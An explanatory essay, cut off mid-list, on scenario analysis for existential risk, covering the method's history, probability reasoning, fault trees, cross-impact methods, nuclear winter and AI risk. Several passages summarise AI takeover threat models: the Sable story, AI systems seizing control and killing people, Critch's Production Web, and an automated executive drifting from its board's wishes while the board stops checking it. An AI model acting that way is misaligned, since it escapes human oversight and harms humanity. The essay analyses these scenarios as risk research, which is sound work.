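# Scenario analysis for existential risk: overlapping pathways to a shared outcome

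## What scenario analysis is, and the claim about shared endpoints

Scenario analysis is a way of studying the future by describing, step by step, how particular outcomes could happen. American military analysts developed it during the Cold War, and corporate planners took it up around 1970. Researchers have since applied it to existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. No such catastrophe has happened, so its frequency can't be estimated from past cases. But researchers can work out routes by which one might happen and ask how much those routes together show about the risk.

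### The basic terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. This is close to the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave in *Existential Risks*. Defining it as extinction alone would be too narrow, as Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level and permanently end advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Either could be about as bad as extinction.

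The *endpoint* of an analysis is the final state whose probability the analyst wants to assess, defined clearly enough to tell whether it has occurred. A *scenario* is a causal account of how the world could get from the present to that endpoint. A *pathway* is the causal chain inside the scenario, without the narrative detail. For example, in one scenario, a radar fault during a Baltic crisis sets off a nuclear exchange, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and civilisation collapses permanently. The pathway is accidental war, lost sunlight, famine, and collapse. Moving the radar fault to the Pacific creates a new scenario with the same pathway. *Convergence* occurs when different pathways lead to the same endpoint.

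A forecaster states what will happen, or how likely it is, and later events can support the forecast or count against it, whereas a scenario writer claims only that certain steps could follow one another. The two can help each other. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI strategy, recommends scenarios partly to identify which questions forecasters should answer.

Scenarios also differ from a list of hazards, which names sources of harm (nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, asteroids) but leaves out how each could lead to the endpoint. Bostrom, for example, lists nuclear war among the ways humanity could end, then asks whether an all-out war would kill everyone. He points to poorly understood effects on the climate, and separately to the chance that civilisation collapses and the survivors later die out. Nuclear war therefore has at least two pathways to the endpoint, and different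 things might stop each one. A list can also fail to show that two of its entries might be parts of one disaster, as when a state at war releases an engineered virus.

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, report that scholars in the wider field admit to much confusion about what "scenario" means. Some writers use the word for a sequence of events, and others for a picture of a future state, however the world arrives there.

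### From Kahn to Bostrom

Accounts of the method usually begin with Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he wrote out a series of hypothetical wars with the Soviet Union and estimated the casualties. FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts that he also described how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards.

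Kahn gave his reasons for working this way in *The Use of Scenarios*, published by the Hudson Institute, which he founded in 1961. There were few real examples of the events that worried him, so invented case histories had to make up some of the shortage. Writing a case out in full also forced the analyst to deal with details he could avoid in abstract discussion, and to notice the points where a different decision would have changed what followed. Kahn admitted that a scenario may be of little or no help with the possibilities it leaves out. When critics called scenarios divorced from reality, he answered that the analyst was not using them to predict.

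Pierre Wack brought the method to business. From 1971 to 1981, he directed the Royal Dutch/Shell division that studied the business environment. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how he and his colleagues at Shell's French subsidiary first combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios were tidy but helped nobody make a decision. The planners then examined the interests of each oil-producing country. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink relative to its output, which gave it a reason to prefer higher prices to higher production. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. They found that no producer had both ample reserves and ample use for the money.

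By 1973 the planners had concluded from this that a disruption of the oil supply was certain. They claimed to know this outcome without knowing the path to it, when it would come, how far prices would rise, or how the various players would react. Their 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

Wack's team also wrote a "three-miracles" scenario, which set out what business as usual would require, to persuade managers who expected it. Oil companies would have to find very large reserves in every producing region at once, though Shell's exploration staff gave each region only a 30% chance. Producing countries would have to deplete their reserves to suit their customers. And because no spare capacity would be left anywhere, there would have to be no wars in the region, no accidents and no unexpected peaks in demand.

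Shell (2013), in a retrospective on forty years of scenarios, describes its decision makers in 1973 as mentally prepared for the worst. Wack's earlier account is more modest. He reports that after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He was also writing about his own success twelve years after the events, and one success doesn't show how often the method works.

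According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Wack and Ian Wilson, his counterpart at General Electric, changed the meaning of "scenario" from Kahn's sequence of events to alternative future states, regardless of the steps that led to them. Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to its futures, but Wack's did not. Work on existential risk mostly needs Kahn's sense because, unlike a company preparing for several possible futures, someone studying extinction holds the outcome fixed and varies the events that lead to it.

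Bostrom's 2002 paper catalogued such routes by the kind of ending. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and "crunches" leave people alive but permanently prevent them from developing into what he calls posthumanity. "Shrieks" realise only a narrow band of what a posthuman future could offer, and "whimpers" are slow declines of an advanced civilisation in which the things people value disappear. He ranked the eleven entries under bangs roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Each category also has an entry for something unforeseen. He warned that people may overrate scenarios that make good stories, because films and novels have made them familiar.

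Bostrom suggested that one could estimate humanity's chances directly by assigning a probability to each disaster on his list, adding the probabilities and subtracting the total from one. Adding is correct only if no two of the disasters, as defined, can both occur. Several of his can. Resource depletion, for example, appears as a reason why a civilisation destroyed by some other cataclysm might never recover. Bostrom also wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he offered this as a subjective opinion after weighing the scenarios against more general arguments, not as the result of such a sum.

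### Two events, four relations

A few terms from probability theory help explain what is at stake in adding the probabilities of different scenarios. The *union* of two events is the event that at least one of them occurs, and their *intersection* is the event that both do. Events are *independent* when the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, and *mutually exclusive* when they cannot both occur. People often confuse independence with mutual exclusivity, although the two are close to opposites. If two events are mutually exclusive, the occurrence of one reduces the probability of the other to zero.

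Suppose the coming century has a 20% chance of a nuclear war that ruins harvests across the world and a 10% chance of a volcanic eruption that does the same. These figures are chosen only for easy arithmetic. If the events are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, and the chance of at least one is 28%, because the simple sum of 30% counts the overlap twice. If they were mutually exclusive, there would be no overlap, and the chance of at least one would be the full 30%. If they tended to occur together, the overlap would be larger and the chance of at least one would be lower than 28%, though never below the 20% chance of the likelier event.

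Now suppose that the world's food stores would carry humanity through either loss but not both. Mass famine then requires both the war and the eruption, and its probability is 2%. Without the stores, either event is enough, and the probability is 28%. The stores reduce the probability of famine without changing anything about the war or the eruption. They are an example of a *barrier*, which is anything that can stop a pathway before the endpoint.

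A risk model is *conjunctive* if disaster requires several conditions to all hold, and *disjunctive* if any one of several conditions is enough. According to the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, disaster can be no more probable than the least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and no less probable than the most probable condition in a disjunctive one. The entry cites Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk as conjunctive and Nate Soares's as disjunctive. It adds that real disasters mix the two forms, as when conditions A and B together would be enough, and so would C alone.

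A detailed scenario is conjunctive because all its steps must happen. Each of the three miracles in Shell's story made it less believable. When several scenarios share an endpoint, they form a disjunctive set, since any one of them is enough to reach it.

### The claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on this contrast in defending their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, it will kill everyone, and its middle part tells a story in which an AI named Sable does so. In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the book's online commentary, they warn readers against taking the story as a prediction. They write that each choice in it may seem plausible alone, but a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely. If each step has an 80% chance given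 the steps before it, a ten-step story has a probability of about 11%, and a twenty-step story about 1%.

They then add that an outcome can be more predictable than the pathway to it, because "many paths lead to the same destination". This is consistent with their warning, since a single story comes true only if all its details do, while any one of many stories is enough to produce the outcome.

In a companion page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch other ways their story could have begun. Researchers might find a method of lifelong learning that makes AI qualitatively more general. Progress might stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI might be slowly integrated into the economy, with each problem patched as it arises, until one day the AIs together could push humanity aside. They say that ten stories, or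 a hundred, would have been more convincing than one. AI in Context's video version is in effect another. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists plot points the video dropped or simplified and capabilities it brought closer to those of existing systems. The story still works after such changes, which is some evidence that its details are replaceable but no evidence about the ending, since storytellers can choose how a story ends.

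Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an endpoint is predictable when almost all pathways lead to it. "Almost all" has to refer to probability rather than the number of stories, because a hundred ruinous scenarios with a combined probability of 1% would leave 99% for everything else. The claim therefore requires showing why the paths that end well are improbable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that optimistic stories tend to assume an AI that is unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align (to give the goals its makers intend). They say that their case rests on the arguments for this in the first part of their book, not on the details of the stories. For a reader who rejects those arguments, adding more stories would not show that the pathways converge.

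Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) also objects that the Sable story introduces a new technique that lets one AI turn suddenly from safe to dangerous, whereas more moderate writers expect many competing AIs to improve over years. The slow opening on the companion page partly addresses this objection, but it does not settle whether gradual progress would give developers time to catch a dangerous system early. If it did, that path would lead to a different outcome.

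When extended to existential risk in general, the remark becomes the claim that complementary scenarios with the same endpoint matter more than a long list of independent risks. "Matter more" can mean at least three things.

- **Probability:** convergence makes the endpoint more probable.
- **Robustness:** convergence makes the conclusion less dependent on any one story, so that a critic who refutes one scenario leaves the others standing.
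- **Intervention:** convergence shows better where to intervene, because pathways that merge before the endpoint pass through a common step that someone could block.

The probability that at least one scenario occurs doesn't determine whether the scenarios share a step that could be blocked. For the same individual probabilities, this combined probability is higher for independent risks than for scenarios that tend to occur together, yet independent risks may have no common step. Ten variants of the Sable story would survive the refutation of any one plot, but if all ten need the same premise about alignment, their combined probability can't exceed the probability of that premise. An asteroid impact and a great eruption could both cut harvests by dimming the sun, so a food supply that did not need sunlight would guard against both, however small their combined probability.

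## Define the endpoint and write the scenarios

Whether two scenarios converge depends on how the analyst defines the endpoint. With a loose enough definition, almost any two disasters share one.

### Three permanent outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual preprint, separates three outcomes that people often conflate when debating AI. It sets out what an argument for each outcome would have to show, and it estimates no probabilities. The definitions work equally well for hazards other than AI.

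| Endpoint | What has happened | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No member of *Homo sapiens* is alive | Billions of deaths, or a living population that can no longer reproduce |
| Irreversible collapse | Humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation | A collapse that lasts for centuries but leaves recovery possible |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its future, with no realistic way to regain it | Heavy reliance on AI that people could still undo |

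These endpoints can overlap, and they don't form a scale of severity. People could be numerous, healthy and rich while permanently disempowered, and a catastrophe that killed most of humanity could leave survivors who rebuild. Counting extinction as an existential catastrophe also assumes that no successors to our species would carry on what was valuable in humanity's future.

Suppose an analyst chooses "the end of civilisation as we know it" as the endpoint and collects three scenarios. In the first, a nuclear war kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild over two centuries. In the second, an engineered virus kills everyone. In the third, governments hand one decision after another to AI systems until nobody can take the decisions back, although living standards rise throughout. These scenarios seem to converge only because the phrase covers all three. Under the definitions in the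 table, the war reaches no endpoint, the virus reaches extinction, and the handover reaches disempowerment. An analyst who missed this might count evidence about the war as evidence about extinction.

A broad endpoint can still be legitimate. Someone who wants to estimate total existential risk can define the endpoint as any of the three outcomes, and the virus and handover scenarios then share it. The war scenario is still excluded because it doesn't reach any of the three.

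### The horizon and the test of permanence

A probability of extinction means little without a date, because the chance that extinction has occurred can only grow over time. An analyst who estimates 5% by 2100 may agree completely with one who estimates 10% by 2500. "No human is alive on 1 January 2101" is a usable endpoint because it specifies both the state and the date.

Permanent collapse is harder to define because an observer could never confirm that recovery will not come. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a given year doesn't prove permanence. They recommend reporting only that failure, and supporting any claim of permanence with an explanation of why recovery would remain impossible. Resource depletion, from Bostrom's catalogue, is one such explanation, but an analyst who relied on it would need evidence about which materials rebuilding requires and how much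 of them would be left.

One practical solution is to use two dates. "Civilisation collapses by 2100 and has not recovered by 2300" is an event that someone could in principle check. A permanent collapse by 2100 would also be unrecovered in 2300, so the probability of the two-date event is an upper limit on the probability of permanent collapse by 2100. If an analyst gives the two-date event a probability of 2%, the probability of permanent collapse by 2100 can't be higher than 2% and may be much lower. The analyst must also define collapse and recovery by naming the functions that matter, such as electricity supply or long-distance trade, and the level that would count as restored. A society can recover without rebuilding today's institutions.

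The analyst also has to keep the state of the world separate from their own uncertainty about it. A 1% chance of recovery means that the analyst thinks recovery is unlikely, not that the collapse has become irreversible.

### From the initiating event to the endpoint

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that writers on extinction from AI mostly describe it vaguely, without the steps that lead from present systems to the catastrophe. Chin's own models run from a hazard to an event to a consequence. In one, the hazard is an AI model that can help make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, the event is the release of such a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, so the model covers the full path to that outcome, but it leaves out everything that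 would have to happen between those deaths and extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a longer chain. An initiating event has consequences in the world that spread, attempts to intervene fail, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe results. Efforts to preserve what is left or to recover then fail, and the world reaches the endpoint.

In the accidental war scenario, the initiating event is a radar fault in the Baltic. Retaliation turns one launch into a general exchange, and smoke causes famine even in countries that took no part. Several barriers could stop this. Officers might check the warning against a second sensor, leaders might halt after the first strikes, governments might ration food, and survivors might rebuild. A complete scenario explains why each barrier fails.

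Every link in a scenario needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki cite research on how a failure in one network can cascade into others that depend on it. For instance, communications need electricity, and repairing the electricity supply needs communications, so a breakdown in either can prolong a breakdown in the other. They add that such research is a reason to study the mechanism but does not establish a route to extinction. In an extinction scenario, the final links need the most support. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so the writer has to explain what kills the last of them.

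For an AI system that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, the same paper names six kinds of barrier:

- **Alignment:** the developers could have given the system the goals they intended.
- **Evaluation:** tests could have revealed what it was able to do.
- **Containment:** limited permissions could have kept its actions from having large effects.
- **Governance:** a company or regulator could have refused to deploy it, although competitive pressure can weaken this barrier and others.
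- **Intervention:** operators could have stopped it once the harm began.
- **Preservation and recovery:** enough people, knowledge and institutions could have survived.

Some pathways bypass a barrier. For example, when a person uses AI to do harm, the system may do exactly what its user asks, so better alignment with the user's wishes would not help.

Gradual disempowerment follows a different chain of events and need not include any disaster. People transfer important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their own ability to influence events, and finally can no longer reverse the transfer. An organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off while employing nobody who could do the work without it. Delegation alone doesn't reach the endpoint, so the writer has to explain why the organisation could never again hire and train people to do that work.

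Because some routes include a catastrophe and others don't, Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into two parts. Let E be the event that the world reaches at least one of the three endpoints, C a specified catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if C occurs. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Some hypothetical figures illustrate the calculation. The catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding every endpoint after it is 90%, and the chance of reaching an endpoint without it is 1%. The risk of a catastrophe followed by an endpoint is then 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, and the total risk is 1.5%. An analyst who studied only catastrophes would miss two thirds of it. The equation holds by definition, whatever the causes, so the causal account is needed to show that the catastrophe brought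 about the endpoint.

### Four ways to generate a set of scenarios

Four methods make the search for scenarios more systematic than imagination alone. Two start from the endpoint and two from the variables that describe the world.

The simplest way to write a scenario is to work backwards. The analyst assumes that the endpoint has occurred and asks what must have been true just before it. For extinction, the last surviving groups must have died, so the analyst lists what could have killed them or stopped them having children, then repeats the question for each answer until the chain reaches conditions that exist now or could plausibly arise. The analyst then reads the chain forwards and checks whether each step could lead to the next. Working backwards keeps attention on the late steps, which writers who start from the present often rush. But the answers depend on the analyst, and the procedure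 doesn't show when the list is complete.

Fault trees make the logic of the same search explicit. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised them in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the endpoint at the top and the events that could produce it below. An OR gate joins events if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen. The analyst divides each event in the same way and stops at basic events, which are simple enough to assess directly. The analyst then finds the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest groups of basic events that together bring about the endpoint. Each set outlines a pathway. Fault trees are good at showing which barriers must fail, but worse at showing order and degree, because an event in the tree either happens or doesn't.

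Morphological analysis begins with a list of variables and the values each can take. The analyst forms every combination of values, compares the values two at a time, and strikes out any combination that contains an incompatible pair. The analyst then sorts the remaining combinations into groups and writes a scenario for each.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of this to AI. Their fourteen variables include how fast capabilities rise, how widely they spread and how developers compete. Each variable has three or four values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper counts 47 values, but the numbers it multiplies add up to 46.) Checking which pairs of values can coexist quickly reduces such a total. For example, competition has four possible values and international governance has three,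 so an analyst who decided that an arms race could not coexist with strong governance would remove one combination in twelve, about 1.26 million.

Kilian and colleagues then asked specialists and others with some knowledge of the field to rate each value, and received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. They removed inconsistent pairs, averaged the ratings for the rest, examined the links between values as a network, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar pairs into scenarios. The likelihood ratings can't serve as probabilities, because the survey asked people to rate each value independently of the others. Respondents gave 42% to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 66% to 20 to 40 years, and 43% to more than 40 years, which adds up to 151% even though only one of these can be true.

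Cross-impact balances go further than removing contradictions. They look for combinations whose parts support one another. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from the German research centre where the method originated, recommends it for topics that researchers understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to work through mentally. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains how its researchers use the method to study crises that spread between global systems. They proceed as follows:

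1. They choose the variables and their possible values. For global governance, these run from minimal engagement between states to "thick" governance.
2. They score how strongly each value of each variable promotes or hinders every value of the others, using published research and expert opinion.
3. A program tests every combination and keeps those that are mutually supportive.

*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) states the test formally. Each possible value of a variable has a total, which is the sum of the scores it receives from the values chosen for all the other variables. The combination is consistent if every variable's chosen value has the highest total among that variable's possible values, or ties for it.

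Suppose three variables describe two nuclear powers: their relations (friendly or hostile), their arsenals (shrinking or growing) and mutual inspections (in force or absent). An analyst tests the combination of hostile relations, growing arsenals and inspections in force. Hostile relations add −2 to the score for inspections in force and +2 to the score for their absence, while growing arsenals add −1 and +1. The totals are −3 for inspections in force and +3 for their absence, so the combination fails, whatever the totals for the other variables. But hostile powers might keep inspections going for years before they lapsed, and the dangerous crisis could come in those years. A test for stable combinations can therefore exclude the unstable periods in which a catastrophe might begin.

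Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances may not produce a scenario that reaches the endpoint. The analyst has to work out whether each surviving combination could lead to, for example, extinction, and by what steps. The two methods are therefore more useful for describing the conditions in which a pathway might unfold than for finding the pathway.

### What a consistency test can leave out

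In *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) criticise the use of cross-impact methods without probabilities where safety is at stake. An assessment of a nuclear waste store, for example, should be conservative, meaning it may overstate the risk but must not understate it. Ten variables with five values each give nearly ten million combinations, but many policy and business studies describe between four and eight scenarios. If an analyst estimates the risk from those few, the estimate may omit the risk from all the others.

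The consistency rule can make this worse. In one published example, only three of 324 combinations passed. Salo and colleagues also constructed a table of scores for two variables, each with three values, where none of the nine combinations passes. They grant that when no combination passes, the scoring may be inconsistent. They also accept that analysts can guard against underestimation by deliberately choosing dangerous scenarios and allowing for those they leave out, but they object that without probabilities nobody can check whether the allowance is large enough.

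Their alternative replaces the scores by asking experts how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another occurs. Suppose growing arsenals have a 50% probability overall, hostile relations have 40%, and an expert answers that hostility makes growth 1.6 times as likely. Growth then has an 80% probability under hostility, and the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. The other 18 percentage points of growth's 50% must fall in the 60% of cases where relations are friendly, so growth has a 30% probability there. An answer of "three times" would imply a 150% probability under hostility, so the contradiction is immediately visible. Experts may give ranges instead of exact figures, and an optimisation program then finds the lowest and highest overall risk that their answers allow.

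The mathematics can keep the experts' answers consistent without making them accurate, and there is little data on existential risk to correct them. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) applies the approach to exploratory scenario work. Ross keeps the scores but varies them at random, which can reveal outcomes that a single table would not show. He describes the method as structured expert judgement and warns that the share of runs ending in an outcome is not that outcome's probability.

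### A decision tree sorted by intent

Another way to cover the possibilities is to divide them before writing any stories. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) do this in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for "omnicide", which they define as an event that kills all or almost all humans. They wrote it to answer people who ask how AI might cause extinction.

Their decision tree first asks whether an intent to kill lay behind the event. If so, it asks who held that intent. The answers give five categories, and the paper tells one story for each:

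1. **Unintentional:** machines gradually displace people from the economy and politics, farming gives way to infrastructure for machines, and most people starve.
2. **States:** automated military policies escalate border violations into a world war.
3. **Institutions:** robotics companies come into armed conflict with governments, and one company releases a lethal pathogen.
4. **Individuals:** small groups use simulated worlds to rehearse an attack on humanity.
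5. **AI:** AI systems take control and later destroy the people they no longer need.

The categories are exhaustive because the questions that define them leave no case out. The event either resulted from an intent to kill or did not. If it did, a human or an AI had that intent, and a human acted for a state, for another institution, or as an individual or part of a small group. Establishing this requires no knowledge of how an omnicide would happen.

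The last four categories can overlap, since a state and an AI system might both intend to kill. Critch and Tsimerman make them mutually exclusive by putting each scenario in the first category that fits, so a killing intended by both a state and an AI counts only under states. The probabilities of the categories can then be added, but each one depends on the order of the categories. Suppose the probability of omnicide intended by a state is 4% and the probability of omnicide intended by an AI is 3%, with both figures including a 2% probability that both intended it. If states come first, states receive 4% and AI receives 1%. If AI comes first, AI receives 3% and states receive 2%, and the total is still 5%. A low figure for the last category would therefore not show that AI systems rarely intend to kill.

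Sorting scenarios by intent also takes judgement. A scenario counts as intentional if an attempt to kill only some people results in the death of almost everyone, as in a war that gets out of hand. In the unintentional story, machines deliberately kill human protesters, but starvation and other side effects of the machine economy kill most of the remaining people. The story counts as unintentional only if killing the protesters did not lead to the other deaths.

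The endpoint's "almost all" includes events that leave survivors who might rebuild, and the paper excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. So although its categories cover all killings that involve AI, their probabilities would not add up to the probability of extinction.

Critch and Tsimerman note that humanity's survival logically requires preventing all five pathways. Preventing everything in the five categories would rule out omnicide by AI, but preventing only the five stories would not, because each category contains countless others. The categories also don't identify what has to be stopped, because the same mechanism can appear in several of them. The pathogen in the story about institutions could as easily appear in one about states or individuals. Dividing the cases by intent is useful for working out who must be restrained, but dividing them by mechanism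 is better for working out which barriers must hold.

### A small fault tree for extinction

The tree below divides one endpoint by mechanism. It is illustrative and far from complete in its detail.

**No human being is alive on 1 January 2101.** Any one of A to D is enough.

- **A. Famine under a darkened sky.** All of these must happen:
  - A nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact blocks sunlight for years.
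  - Stored food and food produced without sunlight fail to prevent a worldwide famine.
  - Every group that survives the famine dies out before the date.
- **B. Pandemic.** All of these must happen:
  - An engineered pathogen spreads around the world.
  - Quarantine, vaccines and treatment fail to contain it.
  - Every group that survives or escapes infection dies out before the date.
- **C. Destruction by AI systems.** All of these must happen:
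  - AI systems act in ways that kill people on a very large scale.
  - People fail to stop them.
  - Every group that survives the first killings dies out or is killed before the date.
- **D. Any other route.** No human being is alive on the date, and none of A, B or C has happened in full.

Branch A contains three minimal cut sets, because the war, the eruption and the impact can each be its first event. The writer turns a cut set into a scenario by adding places, dates and people, and explaining why each barrier fails. If AI systems release the pathogen, the case fits both B and C, and the first-match rule would put it in B.

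D is the *residual branch*. It makes the tree exhaustive by covering whatever the other branches leave out. This includes causes that nobody has thought of and combinations in which no other branch is complete, such as a famine and a pandemic that people could have survived separately. A case in which a known barrier fails in an unforeseen way stays in that barrier's branch, so if food stores fail for an unexpected reason, the case belongs in A.

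Nobody can divide the residual branch, D, into steps, so any probability for it will be a rougher judgement than the others. An analyst who leaves D out and calls the sum of A, B and C the risk of extinction has given D a probability of zero.

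## Find out what the scenarios share

The three disasters in branch A of the fault tree (war, volcanic eruption and asteroid impact) have unrelated causes. They share a branch because each can darken the sky, and after that people depend on the same barriers to prevent starvation.

Pathways converge for several reasons, and an analyst has to know which one applies before working out what could prevent the convergence. They may involve the same physical mechanism, or the same social pressure may drive them. They may share only a weak barrier that each has to get past. Or they may be substitutes, so that blocking one leads events to follow another.

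### A common physical mechanism: lost sunlight

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, traces the damage from the explosions to its effects on society. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires produce soot. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. It blocks sunlight, so the land cools and harvests shrink.

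A large eruption throws up ash and sulphur dioxide instead. Science Times' *Nuclear Winter Explained* (2026), a popular overview, notes that volcanic particles cool the surface mainly by reflecting sunlight, but the effect on farming is similar. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, says the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago had physical effects similar to those of a nuclear war but more extreme, and that about 75% of known species died out.

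All three pathways lead to a loss of sunlight, which can be mild or enormous. A University of Exeter team simulated a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia that put five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the first year, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C on average, and parts of Russia by as much as 5 °C, according to *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026). The disturbance lasted about six years. For a global nuclear war, *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial* (Gutierrez, 2026) cites a *Nature Food* estimate that more than five billion people could be left without enough food. Neither result is extinction. Toon writes that estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war range from none to the Earth's whole population.

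The Exeter team took its figure of five million tonnes of soot from earlier studies of limited wars, to make the results comparable. Its simulation therefore can't show whether a real war would put that much soot into the stratosphere, which is the point scientists dispute most. According to Andrew Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), scientists broadly agree that the planet would cool substantially if large amounts of soot rose high enough. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally expect that to happen, but those at Livermore and Los Alamos, which design American nuclear weapons, have argued that severe cooling is unlikely.

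Ross attributes the split to institutional interests. If a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own population, threatening one makes less sense, and he thinks the weapons laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps the threat credible. He sympathizes with the civilian scientists, and in any case a laboratory's interests aren't evidence about how high soot rises. The open physical questions include how much of a modern city would burn, how fire would spread through rubble, and how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

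The National Academies find the most uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in the effects on ecosystems and societies. The fires come before the three pathways meet, so better knowledge of how cities burn would change the estimate for war but not the estimates for eruptions and asteroids. Anything researchers learn about how farmers, traders and governments would respond to several dark years applies to all three, because that response comes after the pathways meet.

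### A common social pressure: competition

Physical mechanisms are the easy case, because soot behaves the same way whoever started the fire. Andrew Critch, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicide, argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that some social processes depend almost as little on who takes part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process *robust*. It is *agent-agnostic* because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

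His main illustration is the story "The Production Web", which he tells in three slow versions. In version 1a, management software works so well that managers automate their own jobs, and companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another and form a web that needs nothing from other companies. They supply people with goods so cheaply that nobody can easily prove harm in court. When people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people already depend on the web too heavily to stop it. The machines then use up or destroy things that only people need, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can live.

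| Version | Work automated first | Banks | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies bypass them with digital currencies | Lose the records they need to audit companies |
| 1b | Software engineering | As in 1a | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some automate to keep up | Demand detailed reports, then loosen rules to compete for business |

In all three versions, companies compete to produce more, automation increases, people lose control, and humanity dies out. Critch describes the competition as a control loop, like a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. In the Production Web, a company that keeps slower human decision-makers loses business to faster rivals. It must then automate or shrink, and either way automated companies end up with a larger share of production. This pressure affects any company that falls behind, so the outcome is much the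 same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

The loop doesn't guarantee a bad result. Critch points out that industries have sometimes competed to raise their standards, and that competition works differently across industries. His three versions assume that human oversight adds costs and that customers, investors and governments won't reward it.

Several readers objected in the comments on the post that competition alone can't produce the ending. An AI system that ran a company for its shareholders could compete as hard as any other and then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, including food and air. If it let them die instead, it didn't have the goals they intended. On this view, the stories describe misaligned systems, and competition matters mainly because it leads companies to give those systems too much freedom.

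Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board, so that the board can correct its decisions. Because the meetings slow the company down, the board tells the executive to act without them, even though the executive warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes all the others would slow down too, but they never reach an agreement, which Critch called a failure of bargaining. One critic answered that a system that keeps its board content while moving ever further from the board's real wishes is a standard example of misalignment.

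Part of this disagreement may depend on how difficult the checks are. If a small team could do one in a few days, the system needs only modest correction, and competition causes the harm by discouraging an easy precaution. If each check took much of the effort that went into training the system, its developers never came close to aligning it. Either way, the outcome requires some misalignment as well as competition. The three versions keep both conditions fixed, so comparing them can't show how much each one contributes.

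### A common weak barrier

An engineered pandemic and a famine have different causes and kill in different ways, but a government that can distribute supplies and keep order could limit either. A weak government makes both more dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's white paper *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* makes this point about the systems that provide food, water, energy, trade and finance. These systems depend closely on one another, and their designers favoured efficiency over resilience. Even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures that overwhelm governments when people most need them.

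The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies similar reasoning to harms from AI. A *polycrisis* is a cluster of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. His model makes three claims:

- **HARMS:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
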